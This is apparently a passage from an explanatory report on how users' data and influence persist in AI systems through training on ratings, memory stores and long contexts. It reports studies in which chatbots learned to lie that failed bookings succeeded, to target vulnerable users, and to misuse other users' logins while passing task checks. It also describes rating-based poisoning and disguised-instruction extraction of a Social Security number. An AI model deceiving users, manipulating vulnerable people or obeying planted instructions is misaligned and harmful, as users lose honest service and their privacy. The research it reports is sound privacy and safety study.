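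Even if the query is deleted, the accepted ramp design still contains her measurements. Storing designs in Drexler's parameterised form would remove the measurements, but a letter to a landlord has no such form. Operators may also keep the query. In 2025, Mireshghallah and Li reported that at both OpenAI and Anthropic, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down could make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user had opted out.

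### Training on ratings and training on examples

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers first train a separate *reward model* to predict people's ratings. They then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared this with training directly on the same examples. They used synthetic Python programs, some of which contained file paths with made-up people's names. They counted a program as memorised if the model completed it almost exactly but a control model not trained on it did not.

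| Training method | Whole programs memorised | Completions that reproduced a planted file path |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Preference training without a reward model (two other models) | 18.2% and 19.5% | 0.6% |

Models memorised little of the text scored during RLHF, but RLHF did not fully erase what a model had already memorised. One model retained 43% to 47% of the 319 programs it had memorised in fine-tuning. The reward model also carries information forward. It scored its training examples differently from other text, so someone able to query it might work out which outputs customers had approved.

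Ratings can also put a specific claim into a model. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that a user who could only write prompts and rate the answers could make a shared model favour false statements, for example about an invented animal. The effect was strong in multiple-choice questions and weak in open-ended answers. Adding a much larger amount of ordinary feedback from other people did little to weaken it. However, training also used the user's prompts, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of ratings alone.

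### What customers have in common

Ratings mostly reflect customers as a group. A single choice reveals little, but thousands that lean the same way can change what the model produces for everyone. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses models that retrain only on their own outputs that users selected. In this setting, any output with even a slight advantage eventually crowds out the others.

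Suppose half of the tool's ramps are straight and half are folded, and customers accept 50% of the straight ones and 55% of the folded ones. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of a folded ramp by 1.1. After 12 monthly rounds, 76% of the ramps are folded, and after 24 rounds, 91%. Nobody could work out anything about a particular customer from those percentages, but the loop can still harm the woman, because if most customers reject low worktops, the tool will gradually stop offering them.

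Models tend to deteriorate when they are trained on generated text over many generations. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) surveys this problem, known as model collapse. It gives an operator a reason to keep adding new text written by people, and customers' queries are the most readily available source.

### Systems that change their users

Customers' tastes can also shift in response to what the tool shows them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call any change in a system's inputs that its own behaviour causes "auto-induced distributional shift". *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* investigates when a learner meant to optimise only immediate results will exploit such changes.

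Krueger and colleagues' simplest test is a game in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds one point to the next. A learner that counts only the current round should defect, and with the basic training method it did. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, which trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each one was still training on the current round alone, but those that had cooperated earlier began the scoring round with an extra point, so the outer loop kept copying them.

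An operator runs an outer loop of this kind when they compare several versions of the design tool and keep the one with the highest acceptance rate. If one version nudges customers towards standard layouts that are easy to draw well, its acceptance rate will rise over time and the operator will keep it. Resetting the model after every query would not prevent this, because the change is in the customers.

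Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but readers' interests drifted further and the mix of readers changed faster.

The researchers tested a remedy called *context swapping*, which rotates learners among parallel copies of the environment so that one learner's investment benefits another. For the design tool, this would mean giving each version customers previously served by a different version. Swapping brought cooperation in the game close to its normal level, although it still reached 20% in some small populations, and it did not work well in the news simulation. Removing the outer loop does not always prevent cooperation either. Without it, one standard learning method still cooperated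 persistently in three of five runs. The researchers built these small environments to contain the effect, so the results show that a training procedure can create the incentive, but not how often this happens in real services.

### Learning which users to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama 3 8B, a small open chatbot with safety training, on ratings of its replies. Other language models simulated the users and rated the replies. Each round of training made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more simulated users.

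Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and received an error message the user could not see. Users tended to rate it badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft, and it learned to encourage the users who would reward it for doing so.

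The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible in this way. The introductory text implied that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and to respond properly to everyone else. It did so even when the text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

The weights contained a way of recognising a type of person and a way of treating that type, and this required no record of any individual. Such a rule is neither a fact about the woman nor a preference that most customers share. Resets give no protection against it, because the model can apply it as soon as her first query suggests that she is lonely and easily persuaded.

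Countermeasures had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little in the therapy setting, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking task, this stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings and led it to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity could not distinguish the model that targeted 2% of users from the original. Williams and colleagues expect paid raters to be less exposed to this kind of targeting, because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

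Ratings from real users contain some of the same incentive as those from simulated users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common form of severe distortion potential occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, while about one in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Training on those ratings would reward the behaviour, although the data do not show that such training caused it.

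*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) tested 15 models for manipulation aimed at vulnerable users and found very little in OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol but a great deal in several others.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Even if the operator's filter removes every trace of customers from the accepted outputs, the text can still pass on traits of the model that wrote it. Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this effect, called *subliminal learning*, in 2025. They instructed a *teacher* model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a *student* model on the numbers, and it came to prefer owls as well. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues explain in *Beyond Owls* (2026) that the preference passed on when both models came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. In a loop that fine-tunes a model on its own accepted outputs,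 the teacher and student also share a base model.

One explanation is that the instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same internal layout then learns the same shift by imitating those numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this account but describes it as incomplete. It also found that the effect is weak when training adjusts all of a model's weights, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to training with small adapters. The teacher and student do not always need to share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits passed between different models when the training queries covered a broad range of subjects.

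Dubiński and colleagues showed that a teacher model can also pass on a rule about people through number sequences. They trained the teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names. A habit of flattering a certain type of customer might likewise survive a filter that removed every conversation with such customers, though nobody has tested that case.

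### Whether facts about people pass too

These experiments concern traits and skills and do not test whether a teacher's facts about particular people can reach a student through unrelated text. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that the owl studies cannot even show whether a student has acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of an owl.

*Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) provides the closest evidence that facts can pass from a teacher model to a student model. The teacher had memorised random data, which had no pattern for a student to learn. Students trained on the teacher's *soft labels*, the probabilities it gives to every possible answer, still recovered some of the data withheld from them, and in some cases all of it.

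A model's finished text seems to pass on much less of what it has learned than its output probabilities do. When Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher model an arbitrary mathematical function, a student model learned part of it from the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text, but none of it from the text alone. A customer's accepted design is finished text, whereas an operator training a smaller model to copy a larger one may also use the probabilities.

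Facts pass more easily when the generated text contains them. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million web passages and trained smaller students from it. A student memorised about 0.07% of the passages, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size trained on them in the ordinary way. The researchers also counted the passages that a student could have picked up only through the teacher's memory, because the ordinary model had not memorised them. They found 18 when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities and 50 when it trained on text the teacher had written.

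A filter that looks for copied text would miss some of the training data that reappears in a model's output. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted a model with only the marker that opens a user's turn. Many of the results closely matched its training examples in meaning but differed in details such as numbers, and the researchers estimate that comparing wording alone would miss at least nine-tenths of the matches. In *The Canary's Echo* (2025), generated text revealed which planted records a model had trained on, although the longest stretch it shared with the most exposed record was 52 of 296 characters.

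One customer's details could therefore reach a later model when another customer accepts a design that contains them. The April model might reuse the woman's unusual bathroom layout in a design for a stranger, and if the stranger accepted it, the May model would train on it. If she later asked the operator to delete her data, a search of her account would not find the stranger's design.

### Outputs that return through the web

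Accepted outputs also leave the service. If the woman's architect posts her plan online as an example of accessible design, any developer that collects web pages might train on it. The design tool's operator can delete its own copy but not the architect's.

According to The Decoder's *New York Times writer exposes how AI models can be fooled*, chatbots began to describe the journalist Kevin Roose unfavourably after he published an article about a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He believes the article entered their training data and taught them to associate his name with that chatbot's demise. In The New York Times' *How Do You Change a Chatbot's Mind?* (2024), Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, told Roose that once a model memorises online text, it is "memorialized" in the model.

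Roose then added flattering statements about himself to his website in invisible white text, and within days chatbots were praising him. Retraining would probably have taken longer, so the chatbots had more likely found the page through a web search. A model that can search the web can bring published information about someone into a new episode even if its weights never change.

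## Experiments on memory stores that persist between sessions

A memory store can do the same with things the user said in private. With most stores, including those behind assistants such as ChatGPT, the service writes notes after a session. These may be the user's own words, a list of facts or a summary. When a new query arrives, the service finds the notes closest to it in meaning and adds a few to the context. The model then responds to the query and the notes together.

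If the design tool had such a store, it might save a note from the woman's ramp query in March that a wheelchair user must be able to enter alone. When she asked about kitchen taps in June, the search would find the note, and the model would suggest lever taps within reach of someone sitting down.

The weights are the same in June as in March, but the answer also depends on the context, which now reflects what the user said in March. In the terms of the proof for resets, the store is part of the carried state S, so I(U; S) is no longer zero and can rise with every note. Unlike an adapter, a store has no fixed capacity, because the operator can always add another note.

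### What summaries leave out

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, tested how the form of the notes affects leakage. They planted three canaries in each of 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a public test of long-term memory. Every canary was a "private session token" such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, one of about 5.6 billion possible strings.

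The researchers stored each history as raw messages, as key personal facts or as one-sentence summaries of the sessions. They then tried to obtain the canaries by asking for the token, by asking what the agent recalled about the user, and by posing as a developer who needed a data dump. Ordinary questions about earlier sessions measured how much useful recall remained. The results are averages over settings that retrieved one, three or six notes:

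| Stored form | Canaries revealed, Gemma 3 12B | Useful recall, Gemma 3 12B | Canaries revealed, GPT-4o-mini | Useful recall, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw messages | 73% | 57% | 70% | 59% |
| Key facts | 29% | 52% | 28% | 54% |
| One sentence per session | 27% | 50% | 2% | 52% |

Key-fact summaries cut extraction by about 60% and lowered useful recall by about five points. On a stricter measure that counted individual facts, the drop on Gemma was at most two points.

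Summaries seem to protect privacy with almost no loss of usefulness, but they tend to leave out random strings in particular. Gemma recalled facts that can be reworded almost as well from summaries (43%) as from raw messages (44%). Its recall of details that have to be exact fell from 40% to 37% with key facts and 32% with one-sentence summaries. A summary of the woman's sessions would probably omit her order number but mention the wheelchair, because knowing about it makes later answers useful.

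Refusals gave little protection. GPT-4o-mini never complied with the fake developer, but it revealed many of the same canaries when the researchers simply asked for them. Such questions are a threat only if someone else can reach the woman's assistant, for instance on a shared computer.

### Deleting every copy

A summary can also preserve information that has been deleted from the original messages. Chen and colleagues tested deletion on 50 histories. With key-fact summaries, Gemma revealed the canary in 21% of cases both before and after the researchers deleted it from the raw messages alone. GPT-4o-mini revealed it in 22% of cases after the same kind of deletion.

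Three more thorough methods reduced this to zero. One rewrote the summaries from the cleaned messages, another removed the canary from every layer of the store, and the third replaced it everywhere with a redaction mark. An operator can therefore choose whichever method is easiest, as long as it also cleans the summaries. However, the test used only 50 histories, so the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

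The deletion program also had the exact string to look for. If the woman asked the design tool to forget the wheelchair, the tool would also have to find the low worktop, the step-free shower and the lever taps. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching cannot detect facts that survive in other words. They also did not test whether traces remained in caches or in *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that the search uses to compare meanings.

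### Facts that no single session contains

Some sensitive facts can be learned only by combining several notes. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another. A public directory entry in a later session shows that the code stands for a counselling programme at a particular clinic. Together, the three sessions reveal who is attending counselling, where and when.

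The researchers wrote 288 invented histories of this kind and used three language models to check that no single session revealed the secret. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order. For a later task, such as writing a message about a changed payment date, each system passed up to five notes to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model instructed not to volunteer private facts. None of the tasks required the secret. A case counted as a disclosure if at least two of three replies linked the user to the service, the place and the date.

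The six systems produced disclosures in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The rate was 22.9% with the full history in the context and zero with no history. These results are direct evidence that fragments from separate sessions can add up through a memory store, as the woman's 200 queries would.

The stores leaked less than the full history, partly because they lost information. LangMem, which had the lowest leak rate, supplied all the necessary details in only 60% of trials. When it did, 13.8% of replies stated the whole secret, nearly the same as the 14.4% for A-Mem, which had the highest rate. The small model completed at most about a fifth of the tasks with any of the systems, so these rates may not hold for stronger models.

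A filter that checks each note for sensitive content as the service writes it would miss these cases, because the directory entry that explains the booking code may not appear until months after the service stores the code.

### Memories used in the wrong setting

When an assistant writes to other people for a user, it can reveal stored details that don't belong in the message. CIMemories, a test by Mireshghallah and colleagues, measures this with invented user profiles. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), the test pairs each profile with tasks such as applying for a bank loan or emailing a landlord, and labels the details that would be inappropriate to share in each task. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that leading models shared up to 69% of these details.

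Models seem to leave out plainly irrelevant information well but do poorly at trimming information that is partly relevant. In *PiSAs*, a test set of 265 workplace scenarios, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol access to everything a team knew and had it gather the facts needed for a decision. The model included 0.2% of personal details unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of private details attached to a useful fact, such as the medical reason someone was unavailable, and 42.9% of facts that only looked relevant. An assistant that tells a plumber the height of the woman's worktop could easily also reveal why it is so low.

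Outsiders can also try to extract memories. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) showed that crafted prompts could make an agent reveal stored records. That agent kept all users' records together, and the researchers expected that separating them would limit the damage. But separation alone does not stop an attacker who gets in another way. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), an attack through a tool the agent used extracted 47% of stored records with 20 triggers and 80% with no limit on triggers.

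An assistant's choices can reveal what is in its notes about a user, even when the notes are hidden. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, tested an attacker who, like a supplier or collaborator, writes to someone's assistant and makes only ordinary requests. If the assistant favours vegetarian restaurants unprompted and later orders vegetarian catering, the attacker can infer the user's diet without asking.

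Their method scored 0.619 on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards correct claims about the user and penalises wrong ones. The best earlier method scored 0.100, and ADAM, an attack designed to extract stored text, scored 0.002. On memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, their method scored 0.500 and the next best 0.180. This test covered only 20 facts per service, all of which the service was known to have kept. Filtering the replies left much of the information recoverable, and stricter controls also made the assistant less useful. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) likewise inferred facts in users' stored memories from routine replies, including facts that a judge reading the same text usually missed.

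### One user's information in another user's session

When several people share a store, information can pass between them even without an attacker. Gupta and colleagues simulated teams in which each person had an agent and some facts were restricted to certain members. Without memory, 14.9% to 28.0% of restricted facts reached someone who should not have had them, depending on how strongly the instructions stressed privacy. Giving the agents private notes and a shared store raised this to 35.6% to 50.0%, even though the agents then leaked less in their messages to one another.

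In these figures, a fact counts as leaked once it is in a store that the wrong person's agent can read, even if the agent never reads it. The memory lasted for only one task. The experiment therefore shows how readily agents put restricted facts in a common store, but not how many would accumulate there over a year.

A shared note can also do harm without revealing a secret. In *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), one user of a hospital database tells an agent to treat "last year" as the past 12 months. The agent saves this, and a later user who means the calendar year gets the wrong number of patients. The researchers wrote 34 such conventions and paired them with questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The conventions changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of runs. The researchers chose pairs likely to conflict, so these rates do not measure how often this happens in ordinary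 use.

Using a language model to remove personal conventions from records before saving them worked well in a simulated office chat, where the rate fell from 57% to 6%. On two hospital databases, the rate fell only from 71% to 33% and from 60% to 41%. The saved records there included program code, and a convention could remain in the code after the filter had deleted every sentence about it. Drexler's catalogue of finished designs has the same weakness.

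An agent that sees another user's login in a shared memory store does not always use it. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) filled such a store with 763 logins belonging to 99 simulated users. For 84.7% of the apps an agent needed, the top five notes included another user's login. One model, DeepSeek Flash, used another user's login in none of 60 runs with ordinary notes and in 3 of 60 when the notes presented the logins as facts about the current user.

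Misuse became common when the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with another person's, worded as the user's own record. Seven models then used the other person's login in 80% to 94% of runs and changed that person's account in up to 43%. In some runs, the agent passed the official check for completing the task while acting in the wrong account.

Naming the owner in each note prevented nearly all of this misuse. Across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the notes named the owner, misuse occurred in 92 runs without the name and in one run with it. But the name has to be correct. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, one model misused the login in 13 of 35 runs and another did so in 19 of 35.

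### Keeping users' notes apart

In experiments by So and colleagues, all 54 combinations of note style, search method and number of notes exposed some logins to the wrong user. Only dividing the store by user removed the exposure. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar result from MemLeak, an experiment with invented users, where dividing the store, filtering the search by owner, and checking the owner of each retrieved note could each block leaks between users.

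A store fully divided between users also prevents each user from benefiting from lessons learned in other users' sessions. Wang, Unal and colleagues (*Who Remembers What?*, 2026) tested a compromise called MixUA, which splits every session into a reusable part and a protected part before writing any notes. A separate writer handles each part, and the one that reads a user's protected material can write only to that user's memory, so the safeguard does not depend on a model labelling its own notes correctly.

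The researchers planted private facts in the working files of five invented users. Agents opened those files in 11% to 26% of attempts. But in about 18,000 checks of each of the four versions of MixUA, three never put a private fact where another user could read it, and the fourth did so four times (about 0.02% of checks). Users' preferences leaked more often, in 0.9% to 4.8% of checks. The rates were 5.5% and 26.3% for two single shared stores that received the same protected material.

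The preferences in that experiment were harmless, such as a date format. The woman's preference for low worktops is also a fact about someone's health, so a system that protects preferences less well than private facts could expose her. MixUA also assumes that every private fact belongs to one user, but the facts about her house concern everyone who lives there.

Separation can also fail through ordinary programming mistakes. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a service that had rules about which agents could read which notes, but one way of fetching a note checked only that the request came from the right customer organisation. After a repair in May 2026, none of 36 attempts to read another group's notes succeeded. *Entity-Collision* (2026) describes a system in which a step that extracted facts from earlier notes dropped the owner's name. The system treated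 notes without an owner as shared, so everyone could have read a fact about one user's private meeting. The developers fixed this with one line of code before it affected any outside user.

### Which limits have evidence behind them

Separating memories by user has the strongest evidence for preventing leaks between customers, provided that the separation covers every way of reading the store and every note derived from another. The evidence for complete deletion is promising but comes from a small test with strings that were easy to find. Summarising helps prevent the extraction of random strings, but there is little sign that it removes the facts that make up a profile. None of these measures stops a store from accumulating information about a user who keeps returning and never asks for deletion.

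Limiting how many notes reach the model reduces leakage in some settings. In tests by Chen and colleagues with raw messages, Gemma revealed 47% of the canaries with one retrieved note and 90% with six, while useful recall rose from 46% to 66%. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, all six systems disclosed fewer combined secrets with five notes than with the whole store. The largest difference was between 9.4% with five notes and 17.7% with the whole store.

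Such a limit restricts what the model can use for one answer, but the operator still holds all the notes, and the next query may retrieve different ones. A cap on the size of the store would also limit what the operator holds in it, but these experiments did not test one.

They also did not test expiry, which deletes notes after a set time. Suppose the design tool deletes notes after 30 days. If it writes a new summary on day 29 that repeats the fact about the wheelchair, and gives the summary that day's date, the fact lasts another 30 days. The same happens if the assistant mentions the wheelchair and she confirms it, as users did in the experiment by Kaneko and colleagues. For expiry to work, each derived note would have to keep the date of the message it came from, and the tool would have to stop bringing up old facts for her to confirm.

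## Experiments on long contexts within a single episode

A service with no memory store can still build up a detailed picture of a user if an episode lasts long enough. The proof for resets puts no limit on the amount of text in one episode, so the longer an episode is, the less a reset limits what a model knows about the user.

### How much fits in one context

As of late 2026, the leading models have *context windows*, or maximum context lengths, of about a million tokens. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, Claude Fable 5.2 and the company's other recent models can each take one million. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input. The website AI Toolbox puts Google's Gemini 4 models at 1,048,576.

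A million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 5,000 emails of 150 words each. If the woman's queries average 100 tokens and the replies 1,000, her 200 queries and their answers come to 220,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the window. Smaller windows used to limit this by accident, and some cheaper plans still do. AI Toolbox gives three sizes for Google's Gemini app, which would hold this much of her conversation:

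| Gemini app plan | Window in tokens | Queries with replies | Time at 200 queries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No paid plan | 32,000 | 29 | About 8 weeks |
| AI Plus | 128,000 | 116 | 7 months |
| AI Pro or Ultra | 1,000,000 | 909 | 4.5 years |

An AI agent can fill its context window much faster than a person typing can, because every file it opens and search it runs adds text. If the woman asks an agent to find her builder's quotes in her inbox, the context may soon include letters from her doctor and messages from people who have never used the tool.

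Some agents may also run without a natural end, in which case a reset at the end of each episode would offer little protection. In August 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* relayed a Wired report that OpenAI was testing a persistent mode for Codex, its coding agent. The agent would keep working until someone put it "to sleep", set itself follow-up tasks across sessions, and use what it knew about the user to decide what to do next.

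### When a full context becomes a summary

Even a million tokens runs out eventually. Some chat services then drop the oldest text. Agents more often use *compaction*, which *Beyond Compaction* (2026) describes as the default in several widely used agent frameworks. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, explain how it works in agents such as Codex and Claude Code:

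1. When the context reaches a threshold, such as 95% of the window, the agent typically has a model summarise it.
2. The agent replaces the context with the summary and continues the task.
3. When the window fills again, the agent summarises the first summary together with everything added since.

Agents often keep the full history in storage, but the model no longer works from it, so the operator can hold much more about the user than the model can use. Summarising the whole history again for every query would be too slow and expensive. For a history of 800,000 tokens, Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that one 100,000-token summary by Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes to write.

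Compaction makes it unclear where one episode ends and the next begins. If each window counts as an episode, the summary carries information from one episode to the next, so there has been no reset. If the whole task counts as one episode, its length has no limit, and an operator could truthfully promise a reset after every episode while running one for years. Either way, something the woman wrote in March can affect an answer in November.

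A cap on the summary's length would limit what passes from one window to the next, but any summary long enough to be useful has room for the woman's profile. Tirmazi and colleagues proved that the shortest summary able to support a given set of questions, at a given error rate, is as long as the shortest message that would let one person answer them on another's behalf. If the questions are 40 unrelated yes-or-no facts about her and every answer has to be right, that length is 40 bits, which a few words of ordinary text can carry.

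Compaction loses a great deal of information in practice. Tirmazi and colleagues put 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that later questions would only ask whether a given item was on the list. After compaction, the answers were little better than guesses, and the researchers used a control experiment to trace the errors to the compaction step. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such questions, did far better in the same space.

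The losses are also uneven. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) explains that summaries drop exact values and exceptions first and keep the general pattern. The depth of the woman's garden might be lost in the first compaction, while the fact that someone in her household uses a wheelchair might remain after several. The summaries in memory stores lose detail in much the same way.

The online essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that compaction and stored memories are functionally the same, since both pass compressed information to a later run of the model. It gives an example, with invented numbers, of an agent that does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each. If half of a million-token window is free for notes, the agent fills that space in 50 days. If it wrote only 1,000 tokens a day in total, filling the space would take 500 days. When a new model replaces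 the old one, it receives the notes and compresses them further, so the notes can outlast the model that wrote them without any training on user data.

### Inferring traits from a conversation

In an early test in 2023, Staab and colleagues had language models infer personal attributes from what people wrote online. Citing that work, Lermen and colleagues say that models use the same clues as a skilled investigator and differ mainly in cost. In *IP-Dialog* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet inferred attributes from invented dialogue histories more accurately than human annotators, all of whom had at least a bachelor's degree.

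Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, tested a newer model on whole conversations. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play 240 people, using profiles from an American health survey, and chat as each one with GPT-5.4 about feeling low. They instructed the simulated users to treat personal information as private and to stay vague about anything sensitive. GPT-5.4 then checked each transcript for 21 attributes, such as age, occupation and history of counselling, and made up to three guesses for each one it found evidence for.

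It guessed nine attributes per conversation on average. Its first guess was right 76.5% of the time, so a chat with about 12 user messages revealed roughly seven of the 21 attributes. From the most revealing chat, a reader could learn that the user was a 43-year-old woman in a medical job who lived with her child, had anxiety and depression, and had recently stopped seeing a counsellor.

The topic made some of these guesses easier, since people who chat about feeling low often have a history of mental health problems. The simulated users also revealed different things from real ones. When Wang and colleagues ran the same analysis on transcripts of real counselling sessions, the model found evidence of a similar number of attributes, but it found evidence of age in 88% of the real sessions and 47% of the invented chats, and of sex in 86% and 25%. Real people seem to reveal more biographical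 detail, which matters for a design tool because such detail is most of what there is to learn. The real transcripts had no profiles to check against, so the accuracy of those inferences is unknown.

Longer conversations yielded only slightly more inferred attributes. The correlation between the number of user messages and the number of attributes inferred was 0.20 in the invented chats and 0.25 in the real sessions, so length explained about 4% and 6% of the variation. This is weaker evidence against accumulation than it appears, because most of the invented chats had between 9 and 15 user messages, and the analysis compared different conversations instead of following one as it grew. A guarded person may also talk for longer and still reveal less.

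Studies that vary how much text each person supplies find clearer growth. Zaman and Garimella found it for age in ChatGPT histories, and Lermen and colleagues found it with the number of shared films when they matched Reddit profiles. A small pilot, *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), found that the accuracy of a chatbot's statements about its users depended more on the kind and amount of information in their conversations than on how often they used it.

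Longer interviews can yield much more. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) describes work by Park and colleagues, who interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an AI imitation of each person. The imitations reproduced the participants' answers to other questions with a reported accuracy of 85%. At 150 words a minute, two hours of speech is at most 18,000 words, or about 24,000 tokens, so a million-token window can hold 40 such interviews.

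But a design tool, unlike an interviewer, asks mostly about walls rather than a person's life. In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025), models did poorly on several personality questions, including whether someone tends to find fault with others, because people seldom use critical language unless something prompts it. More text does not help if the subject never comes up. The woman's 200 queries might reveal her income and her household's health in detail but almost nothing about her temperament.

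Models also use long contexts unevenly. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall fall as the context grows, and Tirmazi and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' finding that models are worse at using information from the middle of a long text. Google Cloud's *Long context*, by contrast, reports that Gemini retrieves information with over 99% accuracy. These findings can all be true, because finding one stated fact is easier than combining twenty scattered hints. Short chats like those in the mental health experiment use a tiny part of a modern context window, so they don't show how much a model could infer from a full one. A model's weakness in the middle of a text is also not a dependable safeguard, because an operator with the transcript can split it up and process each part separately.

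### What answers reveal about the context

A long context is also a risk if the model's answers go to other people. Fairoze and colleagues studied this as a game between a challenger, who sets up the model, and an adversary, who tries to work out whether its context has some property, such as containing a particular fact about the user:

1. The challenger draws a context at random. The adversary does not see it.
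2. The adversary sends the model a series of permitted prompts and reads the replies.
3. The adversary guesses whether the fact was in the context.

Before the game, the adversary practises on the same public model with its own contexts. It knows which of them contained the fact, so it can train a classifier to tell from the model's replies whether the fact was present. It has to do this preparation only once and can then use the classifier against anybody who uses that model.

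For the version with user memories, Fairoze and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random subset of 15 stored facts about an invented user and had it carry out tasks such as writing letters. They compared their trained classifier with a language-model judge that looked for signs of each fact in the text:

| Adversary | Facts present that it detected | False alarms on absent facts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
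| Language-model judge | 8.2% | 2.4% | 5.8 points |
| Trained classifier | 63.8% | 31.9% | 31.9 points |
| Trained classifier, set to the judge's false-alarm rate | 14.0% | 2.4% | 11.6 points |

At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier detected 1.7 times as many facts as the judge, including some that the letters never mentioned. A privacy test that only checks the wording will miss those unmentioned facts. However, the result comes from one model and one invented profile, and a 14% detection rate is far from a complete record. The adversary also has to think of a fact before using the classifier to check whether it was present.

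Secret numbers leaked more reliably. Fairoze and colleagues gave eight models a secret number with an instruction never to reveal it, then made harmless requests, such as asking for a list of numbers. They recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, but two models never leaked secrets of that length at a rate above chance.

The likely cause is that the model avoids the secret. Suppose the woman's door code is 47 and her assistant has to protect it. If the assistant chose numbers evenly, someone who asked for 1,000 random two-digit numbers would see 47 about ten times. It would be missing by chance only about once in 23,000 attempts, so its absence would reveal the code. Real models do not choose numbers evenly, so the adversary has to practise first.

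Stronger instructions therefore made the problem worse. When Claude Opus 4.6 had a long, formal policy on confidentiality, the adversary recovered 64% of the digits of two-digit secrets. With a short instruction it recovered 5%, below the 10% expected from guessing. For other numbers in the context, which the model hadn't been told to protect, the adversary did no better than guessing. The woman's garden depth would probably not leak this way unless somebody labelled it secret.

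A longer context makes a secret harder to extract from some models but not from others. In another experiment, the adversary sent personal assistants a disguised instruction to reveal the first digit of the user's Social Security number through the number of exclamation marks in a reply, then asked for the remaining digits in the same way. When the first step worked, the adversary obtained the other eight digits from Claude Opus 4.6 in 92% of trials with contexts of up to 16,000 tokens and 57% of trials with 64,000 or more. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 41% to 53%. The Social Security number was always near the top of the user's file, so these figures may not apply to a fact in the middle of a long history.

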